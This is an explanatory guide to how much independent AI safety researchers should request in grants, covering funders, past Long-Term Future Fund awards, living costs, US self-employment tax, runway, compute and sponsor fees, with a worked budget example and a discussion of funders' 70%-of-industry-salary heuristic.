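# How much independent AI safety researchers should request and be paid in grants

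## Who funds independent AI safety researchers and what they have paid

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, accidents or the pursuit of goals their developers never intended. Much of this work is done at AI companies, universities and nonprofit institutes. Independent researchers work without an employer, are usually self-employed, and live on grants from charitable funders. A few are senior people with their own research agendas, but many are recent graduates, doctoral students or software engineers trying to move into the field.

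A grant is a fixed sum for a described piece of work over a stated term, often between three months and a year, with no promise of further funding. The funder doesn't provide health insurance or an office, and the grantee handles taxes that an employer would otherwise handle. Employers usually have a pay scale, but a grant applicant proposes a budget, often with no scale to consult, and the funder accepts it, changes it or turns the application down. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*, a programme for individuals, asks for a budget of no more than half a page alongside a 250-word proposal.

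Grants vary too much in length and in what they cover for their totals to be compared directly. The stipend is the part of a grant that pays the researcher personally, as distinct from research costs such as travel, equipment or compute (rented processing time). Annualised pay is the stipend converted to a twelve-month, full-time rate. For example, a six-month stipend of $30,000 is annualised pay of $60,000, or $120,000 if the researcher worked half-time. All sums are in US dollars.

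### The funders at the end of 2026

Until 2026, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was the obvious place for an individual to apply directly for a grant. It opened in 2017 and belonged to EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds inside the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Fund managers assessed the applications and their budgets, and most of these managers spent the bulk of their time on other AI safety work. By EA Funds' count, the LTFF made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million in total.

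The Long-Term Future Fund is now closing. Its *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) gives the managers' reasons: other funders had begun making the same kinds of grant, the managers had other work they thought more valuable, and some of the grants they most wanted to make, including grants to individuals, were legally awkward for the charity that housed the fund. They planned to spend about $2.8 million of the remaining balance on existing applications and similar projects, and to give about $0.9 million to a successor.

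That successor is the Transformative AI Fund, also at EA Funds, with a full-time head, Lowe Lundin. Individuals can apply at any time. EA Funds expects grants to typically be below $150,000 and describes anything above $300,000 as rare. The fund began with roughly $1 million, enough for about ten grants of $100,000, so what it can pay depends on how much Lundin's team raises.

Several former LTFF managers have moved their grantmaking to Lightcone Commons, a platform launched in 2026 by Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong. About $20 million was planned for the first round. Paid evaluators recommend grants, and donors choose which evaluators to follow and have the final say over their own money. First-round decisions have been made, and Lightcone intends to hold another round roughly every three months. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, individuals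 can apply without a charity behind them. If the platform judges their work to be charitable, it provides fiscal sponsorship, in which a charity receives the grant on the applicant's behalf. Applicants in Russia and India probably cannot receive money.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has a stricter rule on fiscal sponsorship. As of March 2026, it would not recommend money for an independent researcher who did not have an agreement with a fiscal sponsor before applying. SFF's evaluators, whom it calls recommenders, advise donors, chiefly Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and separate organizations send the money. The *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* put the year's total at $20–40 million across all causes. April applicants to the main round were due to hear in September and receive money before the end of the year. That wait of up to eight months is hard for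 someone who needs the grant to pay rent. SFF's faster "speculation grants" go out on a rolling basis, most of them within a month of approval.

Applicants to Manifund, including individuals, post a proposal and a budget publicly on its website. Donors then choose what to fund, as do "regrantors", people to whom Manifund has given a sum to spend at their own discretion. A regrantor can make a grant alone. Joel Becker, for example, gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a young AI safety group in Sydney. The site is still active, and Lightcone Commons draws applications from it.

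Coefficient Giving, a large foundation called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, also accepts applications from individuals, and its own staff decide which to fund. Its career programme is open to people in any country, and it aims to review proposals within six weeks. In May 2026 it began temporarily evaluating them jointly with BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that offers similar grants. The programme is for people entering or changing careers, such as a physicist with a new doctorate who wants six months to study machine learning and try some safety projects. It is a poor fit for someone who has done independent research for three years and wants funding for a fourth. Grantees must report any other income they receive during the term, and the foundation may change the grant in response.

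Coefficient Giving's other calls are open only for limited periods. Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million in 2025 through its *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research, which could cover salaries for projects of six months to two years and has now closed. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which was also open to individuals, had a deadline of 25 January 2026.

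### What the LTFF paid in 2022 and 2023

The LTFF left the most detailed public record of what individuals received. Most of the data below is now over three years old, so it is a better guide to how grant sizes compare with one another than to current amounts.

From March 2022 to March 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund received 878 applications and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million in total, an average of $34,600 per grant. This average doesn't show researchers' annual pay because it doesn't account for how long each grant had to last. A $34,600 grant for four months' work is equivalent to about $104,000 a year, three times the annual rate of the same grant spread over twelve months. The average also includes grants that paid nobody's living costs, such as $1,905 for equipment, and grants to whole organisations, such as $401,537 for salaries and overheads at the Centre for the Governance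 of AI.

In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund published a set of fictional grants, blended from real applications, to show donors what their money would buy. The grants range from $2,000 for a doctoral student's travel to a conference to $120,000 for a year of work by someone with a doctorate in machine learning. A theoretical computer scientist with a doctorate, living somewhere cheap, gets $55,000 for a year. A physics doctoral student moving into AI safety gets $7,500 for four months, or $22,500 a year, while a recent master's graduate working with a senior researcher gets $75,000 for nine months, or $100,000 a year. A cybersecurity graduate with a doctorate gets $50 an hour, which would come to $104,000 over a 2,080-hour working year.

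The actual grants varied even more. The table shows six that the fund approved between October 2022 and April 2023. The last column is calculated as if each grant were entirely a stipend for full-time work. "Alignment" is the part of AI safety concerned with making systems pursue the goals people intend.

| Researcher | Work | Grant | Term | Annualised pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iván Godoy | Study and alignment research; starting a local group in Buenos Aires | $6,000 | 6 months | $12,000 |
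| Vanessa Kosoy | Mathematical theory of alignment | $100,000 | 2 years | $50,000 |
| Garrett Baker | Alignment research | $96,000 | 12 months | $96,000 |
| Nicholas Kees Dupuis | Making language models useful to alignment researchers | $120,000 | 12 months | $120,000 |
| Simon Möller | Moving into technical AI safety | $65,000 | 6 months | $130,000 |
| Alexander Turner | How training gives a model its values | $220,000 | 1 year | $220,000 |

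Kosoy's line in the table is misleading because the LTFF was paying only half of her stipend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, paid the other half, so her actual rate was about $100,000. Turner's grant had been approved but not yet paid out when the fund published it. Turner's earlier grants were far smaller: $30,000 in 2020, $30,000 in 2021, and $31,500 in 2022 to top up a fellowship.

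The highest annualised figure is about eighteen times the lowest, and seniority explains only some of the difference. Möller, who was working through a published curriculum to enter the field, had a higher rate than Baker or Dupuis, possibly because the fund's rule of thumb was to pay about 70% of what it expected the grantee to earn in industry where they would be working. Under that rule, an experienced engineer who is new to AI safety can be paid more than a younger person who has already worked in the field.

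Grants to people who had recently been through MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, are probably a more useful comparison for an early-career researcher. Seven of the grants from this period went to people continuing their MATS projects or doing further work after the programme. They ranged from $24,000 for three months to $100,000 for a year, and one covered a team of four. All seven work out to between $80,000 and $100,000 per person per year. This range is about the closest thing to a going rate in the record, although the fund's managers did not always agree on how much to pay.

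Many grants were well below it. Dan Valentine received $25,000 for a twelve-month move into technical alignment research, Luca De Leo received $14,000 for a year of study and related projects, and Zhengbo Xiang received $30,000 for eighteen months of independent research and study, or $20,000 a year. At the high end, John Wentworth, who had an established line of research, received $180,000 for a year.

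One problem with these figures is that most entries do not give the hours worked, which can change the implied rate of pay. Magdalena Wache's nine-month grant of $62,040, for example, was for part-time work. It annualises to about $83,000, but if she worked half-time, the full-time equivalent would be double that. A few grants were explicitly by the hour, including one of $1,200 for 40 hours, or $30 an hour, to finish a paper on governing AI through control of computing hardware.

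Some grant totals also include research costs. Darryl Wright's $150,000 grant for a year included travel and equipment, and Paul Bricman's $50,182 grant included compute. An applicant who copies such a total into the stipend line of a budget will request more pay than the earlier grantee received.

Published awards also don't show how much the applicant first requested. Godoy may have asked for the $6,000 he received and been given it without discussion, or he may have asked for more. A new applicant would draw opposite lessons from the two cases. The list also omits the 615 applications from the March-to-March year that did not become grants, along with their budgets, so nobody can use it to check whether larger requests failed more often.

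Money was also getting scarcer while the Long-Term Future Fund made these grants. In November 2022, the fund raised its bar, the score an application must reach on a scale from −5 to +5, from 2.0 to 2.5. The bar was 2.9 by the time the fund published the fictional grants. Some of the 2022 applications would have been rejected a year later, whatever amount they requested.

### Newer figures and fellowships

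The sums that funders advertised in 2025 and 2026 are mostly grant sizes, which are a poor guide to pay and would not help a researcher choose between asking for $60,000 and $100,000. EA Funds' *Get funding for your high-impact project* gives a range of $1,000 to $500,000 across all its funds, covering people, projects and institutions. Open Philanthropy expected to make grants of $50,000 to $5 million through its 2025 technical call. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* notice reports an average of about $300,000 for Coefficient Giving's programme to build up the AI safety field. That programme is open to small grants for individuals, but the average includes multi-year support for organisations.

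A recent grant of the same length, to someone at a similar stage in a place with similar costs, is more useful to an applicant than any average. EA Funds is keeping its public grants database and has promised quarterly reports on the Transformative AI Fund that break down grants by size, with the first due before the end of 2026. Manifund proposals often include a budget as well as the total.

Fellowships offer another comparison, since the organiser sets the stipend in advance. Programmes such as MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program take researchers in cohorts for a fixed term and usually give them a mentor. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists programmes open to people outside the usual academic and company routes, including a paid Anthropic residency of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders. Many cohorts for the coming winter had closed by October,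 so a fellowship may not be available when a grant runs out.

An annualised fellowship stipend is not directly comparable with a grant, because fellowships often provide things that an independent researcher has to buy. In its early years, for example, MATS often arranged accommodation and ran from a shared office in Berkeley. A hypothetical fellowship that pays $12,000 for twelve weeks is paying at a rate of $52,000 a year. If it also provides a room that would otherwise cost $2,000 a month, the equivalent is $76,000, before counting any compute or desk space. People may also accept a rate for twelve weeks that they could not live on for a year, because they want the mentor and the contacts.

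Some grant programmes now offer the same extras without the cohort. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* (2026) invited applications for funding, office space and compute, together or separately, with preference for people who would work in person at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin. Other programmes cover only research costs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000, all in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training models, so recipients may still need a stipend from another funder.

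## Working out a request from living costs, tax, runway and compute

Past awards can show whether a request is unusual, but not what a particular person needs to live on. Julia Wise's *Things for grant applicants to remember about living expenses* (2022) is a checklist for people with little practice estimating their living costs. Wise notes that some applicants ask for more than makes sense and others are too frugal.

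### Living costs and benefits

Bank statements are a good place to start. A recent applicant commented on Wise's checklist that they had used a rough average of six months' spending, then wondered whether the median would have been better. Suppose the months came to $3,300, $3,400, $3,500, $3,500, $3,600 and $6,700. The mean is $4,000 and the median is $3,500. The median is probably closer to next year's costs if the expensive month was due to a house move. But if it was due to a dental bill, something similar may well happen again, so an applicant who uses the median needs a separate line for unplanned bills. The same commenter forgot to allow for tax.

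Old statements are less useful to someone who is moving for the grant. Another commenter urged anyone moving to the US to budget for a car, and said a decent used one cost $5,000 to $10,000 in 2022. Wise, who had lived in the suburbs of Philadelphia and Boston without a car until age 36, replied that the need for one was not so obvious and suggested asking people who live in the area.

A US grantee usually has to buy health insurance, and a parent's plan stops covering them at 26. The price can depend on the size of the grant. According to *Form 1040-ES* (2026), the US tax authority's guide to estimating the year's tax, households with incomes above 400% of the federal poverty line can no longer claim the premium tax credit, which subsidises insurance. Anyone who received too much of the credit in advance must now repay all of the excess. An applicant should therefore price insurance at the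 income they are requesting, which may be well above last year's.

Wise also recommends considering short-term disability insurance, which replaces income for roughly one to six months if illness, surgery or childbirth stops someone working. Most policies cover pregnancy only if they started before it, and many exclude pregnancy-related leave for the first nine or twelve months. The budget should also include loan payments, if they aren't already in the monthly spending, and retirement savings, which Wise's checklist omits.

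### Tax

Many countries treat a grant as self-employment income if it is the recipient's main income, according to EA Funds' *Can I get tax advice from EV relating to my grant?* (EV is Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the funds). Many countries do not require recipients to declare a grant that pays only for project expenses. EA Funds suggested that applicants who needed a tax adviser include the fee in their budget.

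A self-employed person in the US pays both the employer's and the employee's half of the contributions to Social Security and Medicare, the federal pension and health programmes. The IRS's *Self-employment tax (Social Security and Medicare taxes)* gives the combined rate as 15.3%, with 12.4% for Social Security and 2.9% for Medicare. For 2026, the tax applies to 92.35% of net profit, and the Social Security part stops at $184,500 of earnings. The grantee can deduct half of this tax before working out income tax, which is charged separately.

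In *Grantees* (2022), a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, Jackson Wagner asked whether a $50,000 grant was better or worse than a $50,000 wage. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher living on grants, replied that grant income had left him considerably worse off than the same amount in wages, even before counting employer benefits. At 2026 federal rates, a single person with no other income keeps about $42,350 of a $50,000 wage but about $39,500 of a $50,000 grant.

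Byrnes reduced the gap with a deduction that employees can't use. According to the IRS's *Qualified business income deduction*, self-employed people may be able to deduct up to 20% of their business income, limited to 20% of taxable income. Congress has since made the deduction permanent. With the deduction, the $50,000 grantee would keep about $40,300, which still leaves a gap of about $2,100.

Another commenter in Wagner's thread, River, estimated that an employer paying a $50,000 salary spends $75,000 to $100,000 in total. That looks high. The employer's share of the contributions is only $3,825, so benefits would have to cost more than $21,000 for the total to reach even $75,000. Adding up the cost of each benefit is safer than multiplying the salary by 1.5 or 2.

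The date a grant arrives can also change the tax owed on it. Byrnes once received 26 months' pay in a single calendar year. Cash accounting, which counts income when it arrives, would have assigned all of it to that year. Byrnes avoided what he called a "catastrophe" by using accrual accounting, which counts income when the person earns it. On a stipend of $60,000 a year, counting all 26 months' pay ($130,000) in one year would add about $8,000 to the federal tax bill at 2026 rates. Before a payment like this arrives, an accountant can advise whether the recipient can use accrual accounting and how much income it would let them defer.

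No employer withholds tax from a grant, so grantees will owe part of the money in tax. US grantees who expect to owe at least $1,000 generally pay in four instalments, in April, June, September and the following January, and may face a penalty for paying late.

Outside the US, a grantee may owe nothing at all. The following reports from Wagner's thread are personal accounts from 2022, not tax advice:

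- **Brazil:** Gavin Taylor, who had a grant from the LTFF, consulted a tax lawyer. The lawyer's reading was that the grant was exempt because it paid for research and was not compensation for services to the funder.
- **Sweden:** Linda Linsefors reported a similar exemption, but only for a grant paid as a lump sum. Monthly payments would not qualify. She recommended calling the tax agency, which is free.
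- **Australia:** Taylor had assumed that Australia had a similar exemption too. Jay Bailey, who was retraining independently, looked up the rules and found that the exemption covered only full-time students at a school, college or university. Bailey had to pay tax.

Taylor's rule of thumb was that a grant is probably tax-free wherever PhD or postdoctoral scholarships are. Applicants should check before leaving tax out of a budget, as the Australian case shows.

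### How many months to ask for

When asked how much to request, Jonas Vollmer, then at EA Funds, suggested working out how long the project needs to test its main hypotheses and get some early results, then adding one to three months of "extra slack and runway" (reply under *Apply to EA Funds now*, 2021). He thought a first request could cover two to twelve months. The applicant could then use the early results to seek more money, or might decide to drop the project.

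Runway is how long a researcher can live on the money they have left when the planned work ends. How much to request depends partly on how likely the next grant is, which Byrnes and Linch Zhang disagreed about in Wagner's thread. Byrnes argued that winning one grant is strong evidence that a researcher can win another, because they will have an extra year of relevant experience and better connections. He had always received his renewals well before the previous grant ran out, though he acknowledged that he was a sample of one.

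Zhang, who has also worked as an LTFF fund manager, thought this was broadly true but overstated for first grants. Funders may pay for a newcomer to test their fit for the work even if they see only a 20% chance that the person will be excellent. If that estimate is right, most of these newcomers will not look excellent when they reapply. Zhang advised people on grants of three months or a year not to assume their funding was as secure as an ordinary job unless the funder had explicitly said so.

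Zhang's advice is a better basis for a first budget than Byrnes's. Byrnes made an exception for a general fall in funding, which he thought unlikely for the major causes, but the LTFF raised its bar for grants three months later.

Delays are another reason for slack. Nicole S and calebp (2025) announced in *EA Funds' Grantmaking Pause runs 1 June* that EA Funds would stop processing new grant recommendations for two months, so requests submitted after 9 May had to wait until at least 1 August. A researcher whose grant ended on 31 May and who applied on 10 May would have used up two months of slack before anyone processed the request. US grantees generally can't claim unemployment insurance, as another commenter in Wagner's thread pointed out, so they have less to fall back on than an employee who loses a job.

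How many slack months to request depends on what the person would do after the grant ends. An engineer who could find work within two weeks might need one month, while someone with a family, few savings and a renewal application that takes two months to assess probably needs three. Applying well before the money runs out also helps, at no extra cost.

### Compute, other research costs and sponsor fees

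Equipment, travel, tutoring, compute and paid access to models each need their own line in the budget. Separate lines let a funder see what the researcher would be paid, and cut or replace one cost without renegotiating the stipend. They also help the researcher avoid applying the tax adjustment to money that will be spent on deductible business costs. US self-employment tax falls on net profit, so a $6,000 compute bill generally reduces taxable income by $6,000.

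An applicant can estimate compute from the planned experiments. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, 1,000 hours on a rented processor would cost $3,000. Another $250 a month for queries to commercial models would bring the year's total to $6,000. The estimate also needs to include failed runs. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP* warns that access may become unreliable and that rental prices are rising, so last year's price may be too low.

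Several organisations pay for compute or access separately from living costs:

- BlueDot Impact gives "rapid grants" of up to $10,000 to people in its own community, such as course participants and alumni, and aims to decide in about five working days. Its first 77 grants came to just over $50,000, most of them for compute and model access. Under its earlier rules, BlueDot reimbursed approved spending afterwards and would not normally pay for the researcher's time or a laptop.
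- OpenAI offers credits for its models through its Researcher Access Program, with a particular interest in people who have little money or institutional support. Granted AI's *1,000+ Opportunities*, a directory of grants, lists a maximum of $1,000, quarterly reviews and a twelve-month expiry date.
- Thinking Machines Lab's credits for training models came with up to six months of access and support, but its *Safety Research Grants* call closed on 25 September.

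Anthropic gives its fellows about $15,000 a month for compute, or about $60,000 over four months, on top of their stipend. An independent researcher planning experiments on that scale would probably need to request more for compute than for living costs. OpenAI's Safety Fellowship also provides compute support and a monthly stipend.

Some funders will pay an individual only through a fiscal sponsor, which takes a fee. Ashgro, which specialises in AI safety and accepts independent researchers, typically charges 5–10% of a project's revenue, according to its *FAQs*. Convergence Analysis offers a rate of about 7% of spending in *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*, but only to projects that spend at least $100,000 a year, which rules out many people working alone. Platforms can also take a share, such as the 5% of donations described in Manifund's *Ways to give*. If that comes out of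 the sum a project raises, a researcher who needs $50,000 has to raise $52,632.

A funder's limit on overheads may not cover the sponsor's fee. The Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* limits overheads to 10% of direct research costs. If a sponsor takes 10% of the whole grant, its fee is about 11% of what remains. If Foresight counts that fee as an overhead, the researcher has to pay the difference.

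Using an intermediary can also change how a grant is taxed. If a sponsor or funder pays a compute bill directly, the money may not count as the researcher's income, which is useful where the rules on deducting expenses are strict. But Ashgro employs the project lead, who then pays normal income tax on the salary and can't use the deduction for business income. In a country like Brazil, a researcher paid a salary could lose a tax exemption that applies only if the grant isn't payment for services.

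### The formula and a worked example

These parts combine as follows, with living costs and benefits as yearly totals:

Request = [(living costs + benefits) ÷ (1 − effective tax rate) × (working months + slack months) ÷ 12 + research costs] ÷ (1 − sponsor fee)

The effective tax rate is the total tax as a share of the annual stipend. Without a sponsor, the fee is zero.

The researcher in this example is single, lives in a US state with no income tax, has no other income, and wants to work for twelve months with two months of slack. The costs below are invented, but the federal tax figures are the real ones for 2026. A grant that starts in 2027 will need that year's figures.

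| Living costs and benefits | Per year |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spending, at $3,500 a month | $42,000 |
| Health insurance | $7,200 |
| Retirement savings | $4,200 |
| Student loan payments | $3,000 |
| Unplanned bills | $3,000 |
| Disability insurance | $600 |
| **Total** | **$60,000** |

The stipend has to cover tax at a rate that depends on the stipend itself, so the researcher has to start with a guess. At 20%, the stipend is $60,000 ÷ 0.8, or $75,000. The tax on $75,000 is about 22.8%, which raises the stipend to about $77,700. The rate on that is about 23.2%, which gives about $78,100. After a few more rounds, the stipend settles at $78,212.

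At that figure, self-employment tax is $11,051. Subtracting half of that tax and the $16,100 standard deduction leaves taxable income of about $56,586. Income tax is $5,800 on the first $50,400 and 22% of the rest, for a total of $7,161. The two taxes add up to $18,212, or 23.3% of the stipend, which leaves $60,000.

Fourteen months at this rate come to $91,247. Research costs add $10,000: $6,000 for compute and model access, $1,500 for a laptop, $1,500 for a conference, $500 for tutoring and $500 for tax advice. The total request is $101,247.

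This estimate is slightly cautious because it leaves out the deductions for business income and health insurance. If the researcher can claim both in full, the request falls by about $4,000. But if all fourteen months' pay counts as income in one tax year, the researcher is about $1,500 short.

A sponsor charging 10% raises the request to $112,497. Adding 10% to the original figure would give only $111,372, which is $1,012 too little after the sponsor's fee. Employing the researcher through the sponsor changes the tax calculation but has little effect on the cost. A salary of about $72,700 would leave the same $60,000 after tax, and the employer's contributions would bring the annual cost to about $78,300.

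If the researcher lived somewhere cheaper, ordinary spending and benefits might come to $21,000 a year. The table compares the US request with two requests for the cheaper location, one with the grant exempt from tax and one with an effective tax rate of 20%.

| | US | Low-cost country, exempt | Low-cost country, 20% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living costs and benefits per year | $60,000 | $21,000 | $21,000 |
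| Annualised pay | $78,212 | $21,000 | $26,250 |
| Stipend for 14 months | $91,247 | $24,500 | $30,625 |
| Research costs | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Request without a sponsor | $101,247 | $34,500 | $40,625 |
| Request with a 10% sponsor fee | $112,497 | $38,333 | $45,139 |

Living costs and benefits fall by 65%, but rented compute and model access cost much the same everywhere. Research costs therefore rise as a share of the request, from about 10% in the US request to 29% in the exempt one. If using a sponsor also meant losing the tax exemption, this researcher's request would rise from $34,500 to $45,139 with no change in living standards or research.

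## How funders judge the figure and whether asking for less helps

Applicants can add up their costs to find the least they can accept, but a fund manager may start from a different number. Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) started from the salary the applicant could earn in industry. Most of the evidence on how funders treat a request comes from the LTFF's managers and grantees.

### The 70% heuristic

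Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds, described the procedure in an appendix to Bergal, Zhang and colleagues' *April 2023* (2023), the LTFF's payout report for the previous sixteen months. Once a manager had decided that an applicant was worth funding, a common way to set the amount was to:

1. Estimate what the applicant would earn in an industry job doing similar work, in the place where they planned to work.
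2. Compare the request with 70% of that salary.
3. Grant the requested amount if the two were close.
4. Otherwise, consider a higher or lower amount, taking into account factors such as the applicant's track record.

The fund's chair and the director of EA Funds then reviewed the amount. Parikh said managers used the 70% heuristic especially for new, unproven grantees, so an established researcher probably had more room to argue for a higher rate. Managers were more likely to cut a request that looked too high than to raise one that looked too low.

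If a manager expects an applicant to earn $150,000 in industry, the anchor is 70% of that, or $105,000. The table shows what would probably happen to three requests for a year of full-time work, excluding research costs.

| Requested stipend | Distance from the anchor | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $45,000 below | Usually stays at $60,000 |
| $100,000 | $5,000 below | $100,000 |
| $150,000 | $45,000 above | A cut towards $105,000, unless the track record justifies more |

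The highest request, $150,000, and the lowest, $60,000, are equally far from the $105,000 anchor, but the low one is a more expensive mistake for the applicant. Suppose managers move four in five of the high requests to the anchor, but only one in five of the low ones. People who asked for $150,000 would then receive $114,000 on average, and those who asked for $60,000 would receive $69,000. These proportions are invented, and the calculation ignores any risk that a high request leads to rejection.

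A manager has little reason to raise the low request. The applicant has offered to do the work for $60,000, and the $45,000 saved would pay for about five months of another researcher's time at the anchor rate.

Underasking means requesting less than one needs, or less than the funder would willingly pay. The US researcher in the earlier worked example needed a stipend of about $78,000 a year. If they asked for $60,000, they would be $18,000 short. Asking for $78,000 would cover their costs, but they might miss another $27,000 the fund would have paid.

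The anchor is only as accurate as the manager's salary estimate, and "similar work" can be interpreted in more than one way. A web developer retraining as a machine learning researcher might earn $120,000 in their old occupation and $200,000 in the new one, which would give anchors of $84,000 and $140,000. The anchor also depends on location. If the equivalent job paid $60,000 in the city where the applicant planned to live, the anchor would be $42,000. An applicant can help the manager by including their current salary, a recent job offer or local pay data in the budget.

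Requests well above the usual range could divide the LTFF's managers, even when the application was better than average. Zhang's answer to *What kinds of grants tend to be most controversial among fund managers?* (2023) gives the example of a graduate student in a technical field. Paying the student 70% of what they would earn in the job they would otherwise take would mean a stipend far above normal academic pay. Universities can pay students less partly because many want the prestige and a route to a professorship. Most of the LTFF's graduate students wanted neither very much, and had often chosen graduate school for the technical mentorship. Paying them the fund's normal rate would be expensive and would look odd in their departments, but the academic rate would leave them worse off than other grantees whose work might be less valuable.

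Zhang called the 70% rule "our normal policy" in September 2023, and the Long-Term Future Fund's later budgeting was consistent with it. In December 2024, the fund's *A qualitative case for LTFF* estimated that $1 million would pay for roughly ten person-years of work, or about $100,000 each. A stipend of that size is 70% of an industry salary of about $143,000.

The Long-Term Future Fund's closure announcement in August 2026 doesn't mention stipends. EA Funds' announcement of the Transformative AI Fund gives typical grant sizes but no rule for setting pay. Parikh is advising the new fund, but it may not use the same percentage.

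### When a lower price can help

Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) also considered cost when deciding whether to fund an application at all. According to the fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023), the manager leading on an application assessed its benefits, drawbacks and cost before scoring it. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund approved the application if the average passed the funding bar. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, through which some LTFF managers plan to continue making grants, describes nearly the same method in *Our grantmaking process*, with a bar of probably 2.5 to 3.

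Managers rarely calculated cost-effectiveness explicitly. One guessed that they did so for 5–20% of grants. Another preferred to compare applications roughly with a "breakeven" grant, one only just worth making. If an application cost twice as much, this manager would ask whether to fund it or two breakeven grants.

Suppose a breakeven grant costs $50,000, and an applicant's year of research looks 1.8 times as valuable. If the applicant asks for $100,000, the fund would do better to make two breakeven grants. If the applicant asks for $80,000, the research costs only 1.6 times as much as a breakeven grant, so the fund should approve the request.

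But a manager who thinks $100,000 is too much can offer $80,000 instead of rejecting the application. So asking for less helps mainly when managers consider only whether to fund the full request.

The fictional grants that the LTFF published in 2023 suggest that asking for little money did not make up for a weak application. Parikh ranked six months of real applications by average score and worked out how far down the list different budgets would reach. Zhang and Parikh then based the fictional grants on applications picked at random from each resulting band. The table shows the cheapest and most expensive examples in each band, starting with the highest-scoring band.

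| Money available over six months | Cheapest example | Most expensive example |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $4,000 for three weeks of joint biosecurity work | $55,000 for a year of research by a computer scientist |
| $1 million | $7,500 for a physics student's move into AI safety | $120,000 for a year of research by someone with a machine learning doctorate |
| $5 million | $2,500 for two weeks on a paper about antitrust law | $75,000 for nine months of work with a senior researcher |
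| $7.5 million | $10,000 for a project management workshop | $85,000 for a year's move into a new research area, after an earlier grant with little to show for it |
| $10 million | $2,000 for a student's conference travel | $75,000 for a master's degree in conflict and security |

The conference trip cost only $2,000, and the underlying scores took cost into account, but it was still in the lowest band because the managers didn't think the research was especially valuable. The $120,000 year of research was in the second-highest band. These examples don't show how much any one application would have gained from asking for less.

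Zhang also described a typical borderline applicant as a student or recent graduate of a leading university who has some interest in the field and proposes independent research that the managers don't find compelling. Zhang said a stronger track record, more signs of dedication or exceptional talent would have made the application more appealing, but didn't mention a lower stipend.

The amount requested is most likely to change a decision, if at all, when an application is close to the funding bar. LTFF managers scored these applications more precisely than clear passes or clear rejections. When the bar rises, some applications that would have passed comfortably become borderline. After the bar rose in late 2022, the fund estimated that 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year would have missed it. In July 2023, unsure how much money it would raise, the fund put on hold roughly the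 bottom 40% of the grants that passed.

The fund's acceptance rate also fell by about half. Bergal and colleagues reported a rate of 37.4% for January 2022 to April 2023, including applications that managers rejected without a full assessment. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) gives an equivalent rate of 19.3% for the next eleven months. The mix of applications may also have changed, so the higher bar may not explain the whole fall.

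Even in a year like that, a large discount would have to improve the odds a lot to make up for the smaller grant. An applicant who asks for $60,000 instead of $100,000 needs their chance of success to rise by two-thirds to have the same expected income from the grant. Starting from 19.3%, it would have to reach about 32%, so about one in six of the applications that would fail at $100,000 would have to succeed at $60,000. That seems unlikely given how the managers described their decisions. An applicant with more than a 60% chance at $100,000 would have a lower expected income at $60,000 even if the smaller request guaranteed success.

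Someone who can live on $60,000 and would much rather do the research than take a job may sensibly ask for less to get slightly better odds of a grant, even if it lowers their expected income. This doesn't apply to someone who needs $78,000, because the smaller grant would leave them looking for other work before the year was over.

Large requests may also get more scrutiny. In the LTFF's September 2023 question session, Zhang said that two or three people usually rated each application. Daniel Eth, another fund manager, added that more people tended to rate applications that were near the funding bar or where the decision mattered more, such as larger grants.

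A request can also be too small to be worth processing. A manager in the same session recalled that the charity handling the LTFF's payments preferred not to make grants below about $2,000 because of the administrative cost, though the fund had made grants of $1,200 and $1,500 earlier that year. Grants from the LTFF's successor typically start at about $10,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, so someone who needs $40,000 would gain nothing there by asking for only $8,000.

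Lightcone Commons evaluators put projects in order of priority rather than using a single score and bar. When several donors want to fund the same project, they share its cost in proportion to the total each is giving away. For example, donors giving $2 million and $1 million would pay $60,000 and $30,000 towards a $90,000 project. A cheaper project leaves more money for others, so an evaluator who cares about value for money might rank it higher. Applicants don't need to budget for the platform's standard 5% in fees, because donors pay these on top of the grant.

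### Offering more than one amount

An applicant who is unsure what a funder will pay can give several figures. In 2021, a guest manager at the EA Infrastructure Fund, another of EA Funds' funds, recommended listing a range of funding levels and what each would pay for. An applicant might say that $3,000 for a laptop was the priority, but that $10,000 would also pay for further work. In the manager's experience, EA Funds approved many applications at less than the requested amount and a few at more. If a smaller version of a project looked better, managers would probably suggest it instead of rejecting the application, unless the request was so large that it suggested poor judgement.

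Jay Bailey, an Australian software engineer, used this approach with the LTFF in 2022. He had worked in the industry for three and a half years, including a year and a half at Amazon, but had almost no experience in machine learning. He wanted six months to retrain for AI safety work, and spent days agonising over how much to request. He asked himself how much he really needed and how much he would gladly accept, then balked at the answers, even though he believed most people asked for too little.

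Bailey gave the fund three figures: 50%, 75% and 100% of his pay as a contractor. He told the managers that he didn't expect 100% and would have to think about whether to accept 50%. They gave him 75%, which he was happy to take, plus some money for tutoring and compute.

Of Bailey's three options, 75% was the closest to the LTFF's 70% heuristic, though this may be a coincidence. Contractors also often charge more to make up for missing benefits, so 75% of Bailey's contractor pay could have been a larger share of what he would have earned as an employee. Still, if he had asked for only the 50% he was unsure about accepting, the fund would probably not have offered more.

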